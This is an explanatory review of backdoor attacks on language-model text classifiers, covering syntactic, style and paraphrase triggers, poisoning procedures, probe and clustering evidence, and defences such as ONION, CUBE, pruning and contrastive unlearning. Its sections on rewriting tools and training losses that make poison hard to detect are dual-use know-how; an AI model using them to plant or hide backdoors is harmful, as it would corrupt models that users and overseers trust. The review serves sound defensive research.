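# Do syntactic, style and paraphrase backdoor triggers leave detectable traces in a language model's representations?

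## What are these triggers, and what would count as a trace?

A backdoor attack tampers with a language model so that it behaves normally on ordinary text but gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever the text contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The first text triggers were odd words and stock sentences, which a careful reader or a simple filter could spot. Later triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style, or the mark that a paraphrasing tool leaves on everything it rewrites. These triggers leave no odd word to find, so defenders have turned to the model's internal activations, which must reflect the trigger in some form if the model is to act on it.

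*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces backdoor attacks from image classifiers to text classifiers, where the triggers were first inserted words and later style and syntax, and recently to models that generate whole answers. The basic vocabulary and most of the detailed measurements come from the work on text classifiers.

### Poisoning a text classifier

A text classifier assigns a passage one label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. It learns from pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y its label. An attacker can plant a backdoor by altering some of these pairs, without modifying the model directly. This is a realistic threat because people often train on datasets they got from someone else.

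*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021), which introduced syntactic triggers, formalises the procedure. The attacker takes some clean pairs (x, y), rewrites each x as a version x\* that contains the trigger, and replaces the original pair with (x\*, y\*), where y\* is the target label. The victim then trains on the mixture in the usual way, and the model learns that the trigger predicts y\* as it would learn any other regularity in the data.

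The standard dataset is SST-2, a collection of single-sentence film reviews with 6,920 training examples of about 19 words each. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples the attacker has altered, so a rate of 10% means 692 poisoned sentences. Qi and colleagues used 20% in their main test on BERT, an early transformer model and a common target in this literature, while other experiments use rates as low as 1%.

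The attacker also chooses which examples to alter. In dirty-label poisoning with "positive" as the target, the attacker adds the trigger to negative reviews and relabels them positive, so the text contradicts its label. Clean-label poisoning adds the trigger only to reviews that were already positive, so the labels stay correct. Mixed-label poisoning draws at random from both. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning*, found clean-label attacks the least effective of the three. A likely reason is that a positive review rewritten in biblical English still contains positive words, so the model can get its label right without the trigger. The choice also matters for detection, because a detector may do well on dirty-label poison just by noticing wrong labels.

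Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger, and it has to stay close to an unpoisoned model's or the victim will notice. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label. On SST-2, Qi and colleagues' BERT model poisoned with the syntactic trigger reached an ASR of 98.2% and a clean accuracy of 90.9%, compared with 92.2% for an unpoisoned model.

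ASR needs to be compared with a baseline, which is above zero even for models with no backdoor. Cui and colleagues measured ASRs of around 20% when they ran triggered inputs through models trained on unpoisoned data. In a separate test, they removed exactly the poisoned examples from a training set. The remaining ASR was 12% for an inserted word, 15% for an inserted sentence, 29% for the style trigger and 32% for the syntactic trigger. Rewriting a whole sentence can change its meaning or confuse an unpoisoned classifier. An ASR of 30% for a syntactic trigger is therefore not in itself evidence of a backdoor, and a defence that lowers the ASR from 86%, the undefended figure in that test, to about 35% has done nearly all that a defence can do.

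### Triggers without an odd word

You, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries*, give one dismissive film review in several versions:

| Version | Text | Where the change comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | routine, harmless diversion and little else. | none |
| Inserted word | routine, harmless diversion and little else. cf | a fixed nonsense token |
| Inserted sentence | routine, harmless diversion and I watch this 3D movie little else. | a fixed sentence |
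| Syntactic trigger | if it's routine, it's not there. | a syntax-controlled paraphraser |
| Style trigger, biblical | Routine in their way, harmless diversions and little ones; | a style-transfer model |
| Style trigger, biblical | Lo, the routine, a mere diversion, lacking in substance. | GPT-3.5, a general language model |

The syntactic version has lost most of the review's meaning, which helps explain the high baseline above. Other sentences keep more of their meaning. In Qi and colleagues' examples, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure."

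SCPN, a network that paraphrases a sentence to fit a grammatical template, produced both syntactic rewrites. The template here is an opening subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. For style triggers, *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses STRAP, which first reduces a sentence to a neutral paraphrase and then rewrites it with a second model trained to write in one particular style. The paper defines style as patterns of word choice and sentence construction that are independent of meaning. On that definition, a style trigger is partly syntactic, so the two categories overlap.

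A general language model can do the same rewriting from an instruction alone, and its rewrites can be much more effective as poison. With 1% clean-label poison on SST-2, You and colleagues measured an ASR of 92% for GPT-3.5's biblical English and 19% for STRAP's. An unpoisoned model might also give about 19%, so the model trained on STRAP's text had probably not learned the backdoor at all. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to write in registers that are common at work, including legal prose and step-by-step exposition.

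With paraphrase triggers, the attacker doesn't specify a structure or style. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT reword the poisoned reviews, so that "Now it's just tired" became "Presently, it is only fatigued." The trigger is that ChatGPT wrote the sentence, rather than any vocabulary the attacker chose. Li and colleagues attribute the signal to ChatGPT's word-by-word probabilities, which differ from those of human writers. The attack reached an ASR of 90% against BERT on SST-2 and averaged above 99% on three sets of longer reviews, presumably because a longer text gives more evidence of what wrote it.

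Human readers are poor at spotting syntactic and style triggers. Qi and colleagues mixed 40 poisoned SST-2 sentences with 160 normal ones and asked annotators which were machine-altered. On the F1 scale, which combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 100, the annotators scored 73 on inserted words, 87 on inserted sentences and 10 on the syntactic trigger. The same test for biblical style gave 15.

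### What a representation is

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then updates every vector using information from the others, so the vector for "diversion" comes to reflect the "harmless" before it and the "little else" after it. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. It also puts a special token in front of the text, and classifiers usually use that token's vector from the last layer to represent the whole sentence.

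Each sentence is then a point h in a 768-dimensional space. A small output layer computes a score w·h + b for each label, and the model predicts the label with the highest score. With two labels, a flat boundary divides the space into a "positive" side and a "negative" side.

After BERT is trained on large amounts of general text, fine-tuning continues the training on a labelled task. This moves the points, because the easiest way to reduce errors is to arrange them so that a flat boundary separates the labels well. Zhou and Srikumar measured this in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) by counting the groups needed to cover all the points if no group may mix labels or overlap another. For a small BERT on a task with 50 sentence types, the count fell from 113 to 51 after fine-tuning, and accuracy rose from 81% to 90%. Fine-tuning also pushes groups with different labels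 apart, as they had reported in *DirectProbe* (2021).

The same pressure acts on any poisoned examples in the training data, favouring changes that move a hostile review in biblical English to the positive side of the boundary. The model that supplies the representations therefore matters. Biblical English may stand out even in a BERT that was never trained on poisoned data, because it is unusual English. A trace that appears or grows only after training on the suspect data is better evidence of a backdoor.

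### Three senses of "trace"

Researchers use quite different tests to conclude that a trigger is "visible" in a model's representations. A useful way to sort these tests is by what a defender would need to run them.

**Decodable.** A trigger is decodable if a classifier trained on labelled examples can read it from the representation. The usual instrument is a probe: freeze the model, collect representations of triggered and clean texts, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. Qi and colleagues did this for the syntactic trigger, and their probe was right more than 90% of the time on BERT. But the defender must possess labelled poison, and someone who has that already knows the trigger. (A defender could manufacture examples for a trigger they merely suspect, say by rewriting clean reviews in biblical English. That works only if the guess is right.)

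A successful probe also does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. *What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes between information being available in a representation and information having a causal role. The choice of probe matters too. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, reports the concern that a complex probe may infer features the network never uses. In *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Barez, Wu and colleagues still urge caution about drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

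A trigger is **anomalous** if triggered inputs lie measurably far from known clean ones. To detect this, the defender doesn't need poisoned examples but does need trusted clean data to establish what is normal and set an alarm threshold. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random triggered input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 50% is chance.

A trigger is **clusterable** if poisoned examples form a group that an algorithm can find without clean data or labels that mark the poison. The defender then needs only the suspect dataset and a model trained on it. The defender still has to decide which group is poisoned, and Cui and colleagues' clustering defence assumes that poisoned examples are the minority.

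A trigger can be decodable from a model's representations even if triggered sentences don't form a separate cluster. Suppose that clean representations vary normally and independently, with a standard deviation of 1 along each of 768 dimensions, and that the trigger shifts a sentence by 4 along one of them. With enough labelled examples, a probe can learn to split the two classes halfway along that dimension and will be right about 98% of the time. Without labels, an algorithm that groups points by closeness can barely separate the classes, because the typical distance between two clean sentences is √(2 × 768), or about 39.2, and the typical distance between a clean sentence and a triggered one is √(2 × 768 + 16), or about 39.4. A defender who has clean data and scores each input by its distance from the clean average does little better, with an AUROC of about 61%.

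The example is a little unfair to unsupervised methods. Given enough poisoned examples, a method that first looks for the directions of greatest variation could recover the trigger here, because all the other dimensions are identical. In a real model, differences in topic, length and sentiment may well produce larger variation, and the method would find those first.

Triggered inputs can also be anomalous without forming a cluster, since each could lie far from the clean data and just as far from the others. If a group does stand clearly apart, a probe trained with labels should generally be able to identify it. High probe accuracy is therefore the weakest of these findings for a defender, even though its numbers tend to look the most impressive.

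### Inspecting a dataset and screening inputs

Which kind of trace a defender can use also depends on what they have access to. Someone who has downloaded a dataset to train their own model can take their time inspecting every example and its label before training. Any poison is present in bulk, so clustering is well suited to this situation. Throwing out some clean reviews lowers accuracy a little, but missing poison is more serious. If the attacker altered 692 of SST-2's sentences and the defender removes 90% of them, 69 remain. That is about 1% of the dataset, the rate at which GPT-3.5's biblical rewrites reached an ASR of 92%.

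Someone who has downloaded a finished model has a harder task. The backdoor is already in the weights and the training data may not be available, so they are left to screen inputs as they arrive. Each input comes alone and unlabeled, so there is usually no group of triggered inputs to find, and the defender has to measure how anomalous each input is against a threshold set on clean data. Triggered inputs are also likely to be rare. If 100 in every 100,000 inputs carry the trigger, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 5% of clean inputs raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. If the trigger is a writing style, the false alarms may fall mostly on people who happen to write that way.

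## Must a model that obeys such a trigger separate triggered from clean text?

There is a simple argument that every working backdoor leaves a trace. A classifier labels a text using only the model's representations of it. Suppose a model labels a hostile review negative, but labels the same review positive when it is rewritten in biblical English. The two versions must have different representations, because identical representations would get identical labels. Since the backdoor works on hundreds of reviews that share little except the style, the model must compute something that the biblical versions have in common.

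The argument is sound, but it shows only that the model must tell triggered negative reviews apart from clean negative ones. In a dirty-label attack, the triggered reviews are labeled "positive", so a defender who inspects the dataset needs the model to tell them apart from clean positive reviews.

### Obeying a trigger without standing apart

Suppose the last hidden layer has only two coordinates, with clean negative reviews at (−2, 0) and clean positive reviews at (2, 0). The output layer predicts "positive" when the first coordinate is above zero. To obey the trigger, the model has to move triggered negative reviews to the positive side. It could put them at (2, 0), on top of the clean positives, or at (2, 3). Both positions get the same score, so the attack success rate is 100% in both cases. A clustering algorithm can pick out the triggered reviews at (2, 3), but if they are at (2, 0),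 no method can separate them from the clean positives using that layer, not even a probe trained on unlimited labelled examples.

An earlier layer must still encode whether the trigger is present. Suppose the second-to-last layer holds sentiment in its first coordinate and the trigger in its second, so that a triggered negative review sits at (−2, 1). The last layer can add four times the second coordinate to the first and then set the second to zero, which gives (2, 0). A defender who looks only at the last layer will miss the trigger, even though it can be decoded from the layer before.

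Ordinary training doesn't directly favor either outcome. With two labels, the gradient of the standard loss with respect to the representation h is (p − y)(w₁ − w₀). Here p is the model's probability for "positive", y is 1 if the training label is positive and 0 if it is negative, and w₁ and w₀ are the output weights for the two labels. In the example, this gradient points along the first coordinate, so the loss doesn't directly push the poisoned texts towards the clean positives or away from them along the second. Any gap along the second coordinate is a by-product of what the earlier layers pass on. Some of it will probably survive, because a transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of replacing it, so information tends to persist unless a later layer cancels it. This is a reason to measure the gap, but it doesn't guarantee a trace.

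The argument also covers only the labels that change because of the trigger, and rewriting alone already changes some, as Cui and colleagues' baselines showed. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, trained models on clean SST-2 data and then tested them on triggered reviews. BERT gave the target label to 25.5% of the syntactic rewrites, and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, gave it to 47.6%. BERT gave it to 8.9% of the reviews with an inserted word. A model can therefore give the target label without registering a trigger. Shen and colleagues propose subtracting the clean model's rate from the ASR and attributing only the difference to the backdoor.

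### The Hidden Killer probe

A side experiment in *Hidden Killer* is the most direct early test of what a backdoored model encodes. Qi and colleagues had found that the syntactic trigger worked less well on a BiLSTM, an LSTM that processes text in both directions, than on BERT. They suspected that the BiLSTM was worse at learning syntax. To check, they rewrote half of SST-2 with SCPN, froze each poisoned model, and trained an external classifier on top to tell rewritten sentences from originals. They also tested a poisoned BERT model after fine-tuning it again on clean data.

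| Poisoned model | Poisoning rate | Probe accuracy | ASR on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 20% | 78.4% | 93.08% |
| BERT | 20% | 96.58% | 98.18% |
| BERT with clean fine-tuning afterwards | 30% | 93.23% | 91.53% |

The probe accuracies are not proportional to the ASRs, although Qi and colleagues describe them that way and take this as proof of their conjecture. On SST-2, the BiLSTM has the lowest probe accuracy by about 15 points, yet its ASR is higher than that of the fine-tuned BERT. The order does match on their other two datasets, but the three ASRs there are within 1.5 points of each other, and the probe used only SST-2.

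The conjecture looks better after Shen and colleagues' correction. Subtracting the clean models' rates leaves 72.7 points for BERT and 45.5 for the BiLSTM, which is the same order as in the probe. This makes it plausible that a model that represents syntax better also learns a syntactic backdoor better. But with only two models compared and no corrected figure for the fine-tuned BERT, the results can't establish that one is proportional to the other.

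The probe accuracies are more informative when compared with 75%, which a probe can reach just by reading off the model's predicted label, even if the triggered texts form no separate cluster. For example, say the probe reads the last layer, half the sentences in each group (original and rewritten) are positive, and a perfect backdoor puts every rewritten sentence at (2, 0), exactly where the clean positives are. A probe that guesses "rewritten" for everything on the positive side and "original" for everything on the negative side would be right about all the rewritten sentences and the negative originals, which make up 75% of the total. The BiLSTM's 78.4% is barely above that, so the model may well largely obey the trigger with little other trace of it in the layer that the probe reads.

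BERT's 96.6% shows that its representations contain far more information about the rewriting than obedience requires. The experiment doesn't show whether this information comes from the backdoor, because Qi and colleagues didn't run the same probe on a BERT model trained only on clean data. Such a model might do nearly as well, because SCPN's output has a conspicuous shape and the attackers chose this sentence template for being the rarest of their candidates in the training set. *Hidden Killer* is therefore good evidence that a syntactic trigger is decodable from BERT, but weak evidence that poisoning makes it so.

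### When the attacker builds the separation in

With style triggers there is a further complication: the best-known attack deliberately makes the trigger easy for the model to recognise. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, Qi and colleagues don't choose the trigger style arbitrarily. For each of five styles, they rewrite some clean training sentences with STRAP and train the victim model to distinguish the rewrites from the originals. The style with the highest accuracy becomes the trigger. Unlike the Hidden Killer probe, this test trains the victim model itself and comes before any poisoning, so it measures how easily a model can learn to recognise a style. These are the results for BERT on SST-2:

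| Style | Accuracy at recognising it | ASR as a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Bible | 94.69% | 94.70% |
| Romantic poetry | 93.09% | 91.61% |
| Shakespeare | 92.64% | 91.94% |
| Song lyrics | 92.59% | 91.49% |
| Tweets | 78.43% | 72.30% |

The table supports the idea that recognisable styles make better triggers, but most of the support comes from tweets. The other four styles are within about two points of each other in recognisability and about three in ASR. Shen and colleagues' correction leaves 14.7 points for the Bible, 13.9 for poetry and about 6.2 each for Shakespeare and lyrics, the same order as in the recognition test. That order deserves little weight, because the correction relies on clean BERT models giving the target label to 79–85% of the style rewrites, while Cui and colleagues' baseline for the style trigger was 29%. The two baselines are too far apart to come from the same kind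 of rewriting.

The attack also changes the training. Normally the victim model learns only from the task loss, Lₜ, which penalises wrong labels. Qi and colleagues attach a second classifier to the model's representation layer and train the model to predict whether each example is poisoned. The total loss is L = Lₜ + Lₐ, where Lₐ penalises mistakes in that prediction. In the two-coordinate example, Lₜ is the same whether the poison sits at (2, 0) or (2, 3), but Lₐ falls when the model moves it to (2, 3). If a defender then finds a clean gap between triggered and ordinary text, it is partly because the attacker trained the model to produce one.

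The backdoor worked almost as well without the additional loss, which explicitly trains the model to tell poisoned text from clean. On SST-2, removing the loss lowered ASR from 94.70% to 92.16% and raised clean accuracy slightly, from 88.58% to 88.91%. When the trigger was an inserted word or sentence, ASR was 100% with or without the loss. The comparison measures only behaviour, so it doesn't show how much of the separation in the representations disappears without the loss, which someone evaluating a detector would want to know.

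Only an attacker who trains the model and then distributes it can use the loss. If the attacker merely supplies a dataset, the victim runs the training. Several later tests assume this simpler attack. You and colleagues treat the style attack purely as a rewriting of the data. So does *GradSentry* (2026), which tests a method for filtering poisoned examples out of fine-tuning data. It uses question-answering sets where the target output is a line directing the user to a malicious link. Lₐ can't have produced the traces in such tests. The traces in *GradSentry* may still be larger than a typical style would leave, because it uses the Bible style throughout, which was the easiest for BERT to recognise.

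Some styles, perhaps including biblical English, are also distinct from other text in a model's representations before any poisoning. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, chose emotional tone as a trigger because emotional text already forms its own cluster in a language model's representations. A defender who finds such a cluster still has to determine whether the model has learned to associate it with a particular output.

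### A style attack that pulls the other way

A second style attack suggests that a model can obey the trigger without this kind of separation. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) introduced LISM in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*. LISM also rewrites each sentence with a style-transfer model. They tested it on five model architectures, three tasks and three trigger styles, and reported that the rewritten sentences show almost no abnormality that a detection algorithm could exploit. That claim is about the text, not about what happens inside the model.

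LISM does shape the representations, according to a review of the field, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023). The attack adds two constraints to training. One aligns the representations of poisoned examples with those of the target class, and the other pushes different classes further apart. In the two-coordinate example, the first constraint pulls poisoned examples towards (2, 0), while the second might move the clean classes out to (−3, 0) and (3, 0). The stated purpose is to make the attack more effective. *Mind the Style of Text!* adds its own loss for the same reason.

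So two attacks with the same sort of trigger both try to strengthen the backdoor by shaping the representations, but one moves the poisoned text toward the target class and the other moves it away. This fits the earlier argument that the output layer needs the poisoned text to be far from the clean negatives, which it is in both attacks. Whoever runs the training can choose how far it is from the clean positives. The same review describes attacks that go further and train a model to map triggered text onto vectors chosen in advance.

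A missing cluster is hard to interpret in a downloaded model. It could mean that the model has no backdoor, or that training left no gap between the poisoned examples and the target class. A defender who trains their own model on a suspect dataset is better placed, because the attacker doesn't control the loss. Any separation then comes from the data and the pretrained model.

### What happens when defenders remove the backdoor

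Finding out what the model relies on requires changing it and testing whether it still obeys the trigger, because a probe can't show this. Two studies on repairing backdoored models offer some evidence of this kind, though neither was designed to locate the trigger.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, removed some of BERT's attention heads, the components in each layer that move information between tokens. The defender has a private set of clean data but doesn't know the trigger. One strategy scores each head by how sensitive the loss on clean data is to its weights, and removes the lowest-scoring heads until accuracy falls to a set threshold. The hope is that the heads that contribute little to the ordinary task are the ones that support the backdoor. The defender then fine-tunes the pruned model again on clean data.

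These are the ASRs on SST-2 after each treatment:

| Treatment | Syntactic trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning only | 41.73% | 35.37% |
| Clean fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.35% | 28.22% |
| Pruning by gradient | 31.71% | 30.29% |
| Pruning by reinforcement learning | 35.54% | 28.11% |
| Pruning weighted towards deep layers | 37.35% | 33.01% |

The best pruned models are at about the level of Cui and colleagues' baselines, 32% for the syntactic trigger and 29% for the style trigger, so there may be almost no backdoor left to remove, even though the pruning results look modest. But a higher learning rate achieves practically the same result without removing any heads. The differences of 1.6 points for syntax and 0.1 for style are well within the variation between runs. It is therefore hard to credit pruning with the improvement, or to conclude that the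 trigger was located in the removed heads.

The deep-layer strategy comes closest to testing where the trigger is located. It removes 20% of heads in the early layers, rising to 80% in the deepest, on the assumption that backdoor behaviour is concentrated there. It did worse than gradient-based pruning on both triggers. If a few late heads carried the trigger, we would expect it to do better. The comparison isn't clean, because this strategy also chooses heads by a different criterion, how little their activity varies. Still, the results don't support the idea that the trigger is stored in a few late heads that a defender could remove.

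Chapagain and colleagues also plot BERT's sentence vectors before and after pruning, and take the shifted clusters as a sign that the backdoor-related representations are gone. The plot uses clean test reviews, so it can't show where the vectors of triggered reviews moved. Fine-tuning would have moved the clean points anyway.

The same team's second study acts on the representations directly. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, first use Cui and colleagues' clustering defence to find likely poison and infer the trigger from it. They then apply that trigger to clean texts, which gives pairs of a clean text x and a triggered version x\*, and train the backdoored model on four terms at once:

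- The first is the ordinary loss on clean text.
- A prediction term penalises differences between the model's label probabilities for x and x\*.
- A representation term, 1 − cos(h(x), h(x\*)), penalises the angle between their hidden vectors.
- The last term penalises moving the weights far from where they started.

For BERT on SST-2 with the syntactic trigger, the repair reduced the share of negative reviews flipped to positive from 94.85% to 32.57%. Accuracy on triggered reviews of both classes rose from 52.2% to 73.9%, close to the 74.8% of a model retrained without poison, so most of the remaining flips probably occur because rewriting makes the reviews harder to classify. The repair worked less well for Mistral 7B, a much larger model, on a news-classification task, where 69.1% of triggered texts still flipped and accuracy on triggered texts was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the retrained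 model. The study didn't test a style trigger, so its results don't show whether the same repair would work on a style backdoor.

The study's other experiments cast doubt on whether closing the gap between clean and triggered representations is what removed BERT's backdoor. A rival method, which raises the loss on poisoned examples and has no representation term, reduced flips to 28.2% with almost the same accuracy on triggered reviews, 73.8%. When Chapagain and colleagues dropped one term at a time from their own method, losing the representation term generally did less damage than losing the prediction term, though the comparison was uneven because the representation term had a tenth of the weight. Dropping the term that keeps the model's weights near those of the poisoned model did the most damage, raising BERT's flips on hate-speech data from 47.55% to 89.54%, which would be strange if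 repair consisted mainly of erasing a trace.

The two-coordinate example shows why a repaired model could keep the trace. Take a triggered negative review at (2, 3). Matching its prediction to that of the clean version only requires moving it to (−2, 3), where it gets the right label but is still easy to tell from ordinary text. Only the representation term directly pushes it on to (−2, 0). Chapagain and colleagues didn't probe their repaired models, so nobody knows which happened. Running the Hidden Killer probe on the same BERT before and after repair would be an easy way to find out. If probe accuracy stayed near 97% while the flips fell to the level of an unpoisoned model, the probe would be detecting mostly the rewriting rather than the backdoor.

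## Does clustering catch what perplexity filters miss?

A probe needs labelled examples of the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a dataset doesn't have. ONION, the best-known filter for poisoned text, needs only a general language model and some clean text, and looks for words that don't fit. Cui and colleagues designed CUBE for triggers without such words. It trains a model on the suspect data and looks for clusters in the model's representations. In their tests, CUBE undid most of the effect of syntactic and style triggers, while ONION undid almost none. Later tests are less consistent, and in one, CUBE found no syntactic or style poison.

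### Deleting one word at a time

ONION relies on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words, perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th word given the words before it. A perplexity of 200 means the model predicted the text as well as if it had given each word a probability of 1/200. A stray "cf" raises perplexity because the model gives it a tiny probability and may then predict the following words less well.

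The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute PPL₀, the perplexity of the whole text, using a clean language model such as GPT-2.
2. Delete one word, compute the perplexity PPLᵢ of what is left, and put the word back. Repeat this for every word.
3. Give each word the score fᵢ = PPL₀ − PPLᵢ, which *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) calls the suspicion score. A high score means that the text reads better without the word.
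4. Remove every word that scores above a threshold and pass the rest to the classifier. The threshold comes from clean validation data, according to *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023).

Suppose "routine, harmless diversion and little else. cf" has a perplexity of 600, and deleting "cf" lowers it to 250. The score of "cf" is then 350. Deleting "harmless" might lower the perplexity to 590, for a score of 10. With any threshold between the two scores, the filter removes the trigger and leaves the review intact.

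In the syntactic rewrite "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure," every word is where a fluent writer might put it. Deleting "pleasure" breaks the sentence and probably raises the perplexity, which gives the word a negative score. Deleting "when" also leaves a flawed sentence, with two clauses joined only by a comma. Even if ONION deleted "when", most of the structure would survive, and the model might still respond to it.

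Qi and colleagues ran ONION on their own attack and on three insertion attacks, using three datasets. On average, it lowered the ASR by less than 1.2 points for the syntactic trigger and by about 41 points for the insertion attacks. Qi and colleagues report a drop of more than 40 points for each insertion attack, but the average drop in their figures for inserted sentences is only 34 points. For BERT on SST-2, the ASR fell from 100% to 40% with an inserted word, from 100% to 81% with an inserted sentence, and from 98.2% to 98.0% with the syntactic trigger.

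Inserted sentences are an intermediate case because several words carry the trigger together. Deleting "movie" from "I watch this 3D movie" leaves four intrusive words and may make them read worse. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) used ONION to flag whole inputs, counting an input as poisoned if removing its suspicious words changed the predicted label. On SST-2, ONION caught 80% of the inputs with an inserted word and none of those with an inserted sentence. With five different syntactic templates, it caught between 2% and 9%. ONION therefore has trouble with any trigger that a single deletion doesn't remove, not just abstract ones.

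### The perplexity of the whole text

ONION compares a text only with shortened versions of itself, so it can miss a text that is slightly odd throughout. A filter could instead compare the perplexity of whole texts. Whether this works depends on the dataset and on the tool that rewrote the poisoned texts.

In *Hidden Killer*, the syntactic rewrites had a mean perplexity of 187, compared with 224 for normal reviews, 249 for reviews with an inserted sentence and 302 for those with an inserted word. The rewrites were easier to predict than real reviews. This is partly a result of selection, because Qi and colleagues used GPT-2 to discard rewrites with very high perplexity. Cui and colleagues measured how much each trigger changed the mean perplexity on SST-2, on HSOL, a collection of short posts for detecting hate speech, and on AG's News, which sorts news items into four topics:

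| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | +413 | +1,374 | +18 |
| Inserted sentence | −142 | −174 | +32 |
| Syntactic | −167 | −103 | +635 |
| Style | +228 | −266 | −15 |

No single perplexity rule works for the whole table. The syntactic trigger raises perplexity on AG's News but lowers it on the other two datasets, where a filter that flags high perplexity would fail. The news items are about twice as long as the film reviews, and SCPN seems to handle them badly, adding about five grammatical errors to each.

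Mean perplexity is also a poor guide to how many texts a filter would catch. Perplexity is exponential in the average log-probability, so a few garbled texts can raise the mean by hundreds while most of the rewrites have ordinary perplexity. AUROC is more useful because it depends only on how the texts rank by perplexity.

*Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs for several scores that need neither the poisoned model nor clean examples. The simplest is the text's log-probability. Another uses ONION to score the whole text. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) describes a version of this that treats a large change in perplexity after deleting a word as a sign of poison.

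Peng and colleagues' own method, NETE, masks about a tenth of the words in a text, uses the T5 model to fill the gaps, and measures how far the text's log-probability falls. It repeats this with different words (50 times is enough) and scales the average fall by its spread. The fall is smaller for poisoned texts than for clean ones, probably because a few substitutions lower a text's probability less if it was already low.

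The table gives the range of AUROCs over three datasets, which consist of Yelp reviews, offensive posts and Covid-19 misinformation:

| Trigger | Log-probability | ONION score | NETE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 62–77% | 54–72% | 65–83% |
| Inserted sentence | 64–77% | 60–77% | 71–80% |
| Syntactic | 77–95% | 71–95% | 89–98% |
| Style, poetry | 72–90% | 67–88% | 87–96% |
| Style, Shakespeare | 65–90% | 54–82% | 70–94% |
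| Style, lyrics | 42–73% | 34–71% | 76–91% |
| Style, formal | 45–68% | 37–62% | 66–88% |

On the whole, all three scores detect the syntactic trigger better than an inserted word, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. ONION is nearly useless at removing the syntactic trigger, but the two findings are compatible. A score based on the change in perplexity probably tends to be higher when the perplexity starts high, so it can rank an odd text as suspicious without identifying any word worth deleting.

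The scores work less well on styles close to ordinary writing. For formal rewrites of the offensive posts, the log-probability score has an AUROC of 45%, so it ranks clean posts as slightly more suspicious than poisoned ones. NETE reaches only 66% on the same rewrites.

None of these scores uses the backdoored model, so a text gets the same score whether or not anyone has trained a model to respond to it. They can help clean a dataset, but they are not evidence of a trace in a model's representations.

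### Human readers with some practice

People, too, can spot syntactic triggers better than the first test suggested. In that test, Qi and colleagues' annotators scored an F1 of 9.90 on the poisoned sentences and 89.27 on the normal ones, which implies that they caught only about 2 of the 40 poisoned sentences.

You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, ran a similar test with seven students, all native English speakers. The students missed 38% of the syntactic rewrites. They also missed 36% of the biblical rewrites by Llama 3, a general language model, and 54% of its rewrites in the style of tweets.

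The students had much more favourable conditions than Qi and colleagues' annotators. Half the sentences on each page were poisoned, compared with a fifth in the earlier test. The students had also just spent a session comparing such rewrites with their originals, and had seen worked examples of poison. People can apparently learn to recognise SCPN's output once they know what to look for. Someone checking a downloaded dataset for an unknown trigger is more like Qi and colleagues' annotators.

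The raters missed 94% of plain paraphrases, which Llama 3 wrote without any instruction about style. This is weak evidence that paraphrase triggers are hard to detect, because these paraphrases barely created a backdoor. With 5% of the training data poisoned this way, the attack success rate (ASR) was only 11%.

### How CUBE clusters a dataset

Cui and colleagues began by plotting the last-layer representations of a BERT model trained on SST-2 with inserted-word poison. By the end of training, the poisoned reviews had moved into a cluster of their own. CUBE turns this observation into a filter:

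1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset in the usual way, poison included.
2. Run every training example through the classifier and record its representation.
3. Reduce each representation to 10 numbers with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep every point close to its original nearest neighbours.
4. Group the points with HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones. It doesn't need the number of clusters in advance and can leave stray points out of every cluster.
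5. For each label, keep the largest cluster and discard everything else.

The defender then trains a new model on what remains. The method needs no clean data and no guess about the trigger.

UMAP doesn't strengthen a weak trace. In the earlier 768-dimensional example, triggered sentences are almost as close to clean ones as to each other. UMAP would preserve those neighbours, so the trigger would stay hidden. CUBE can succeed only if the trigger accounts for much of the variation among texts with the same label. Fine-tuning helps by reducing the rest of that variation.

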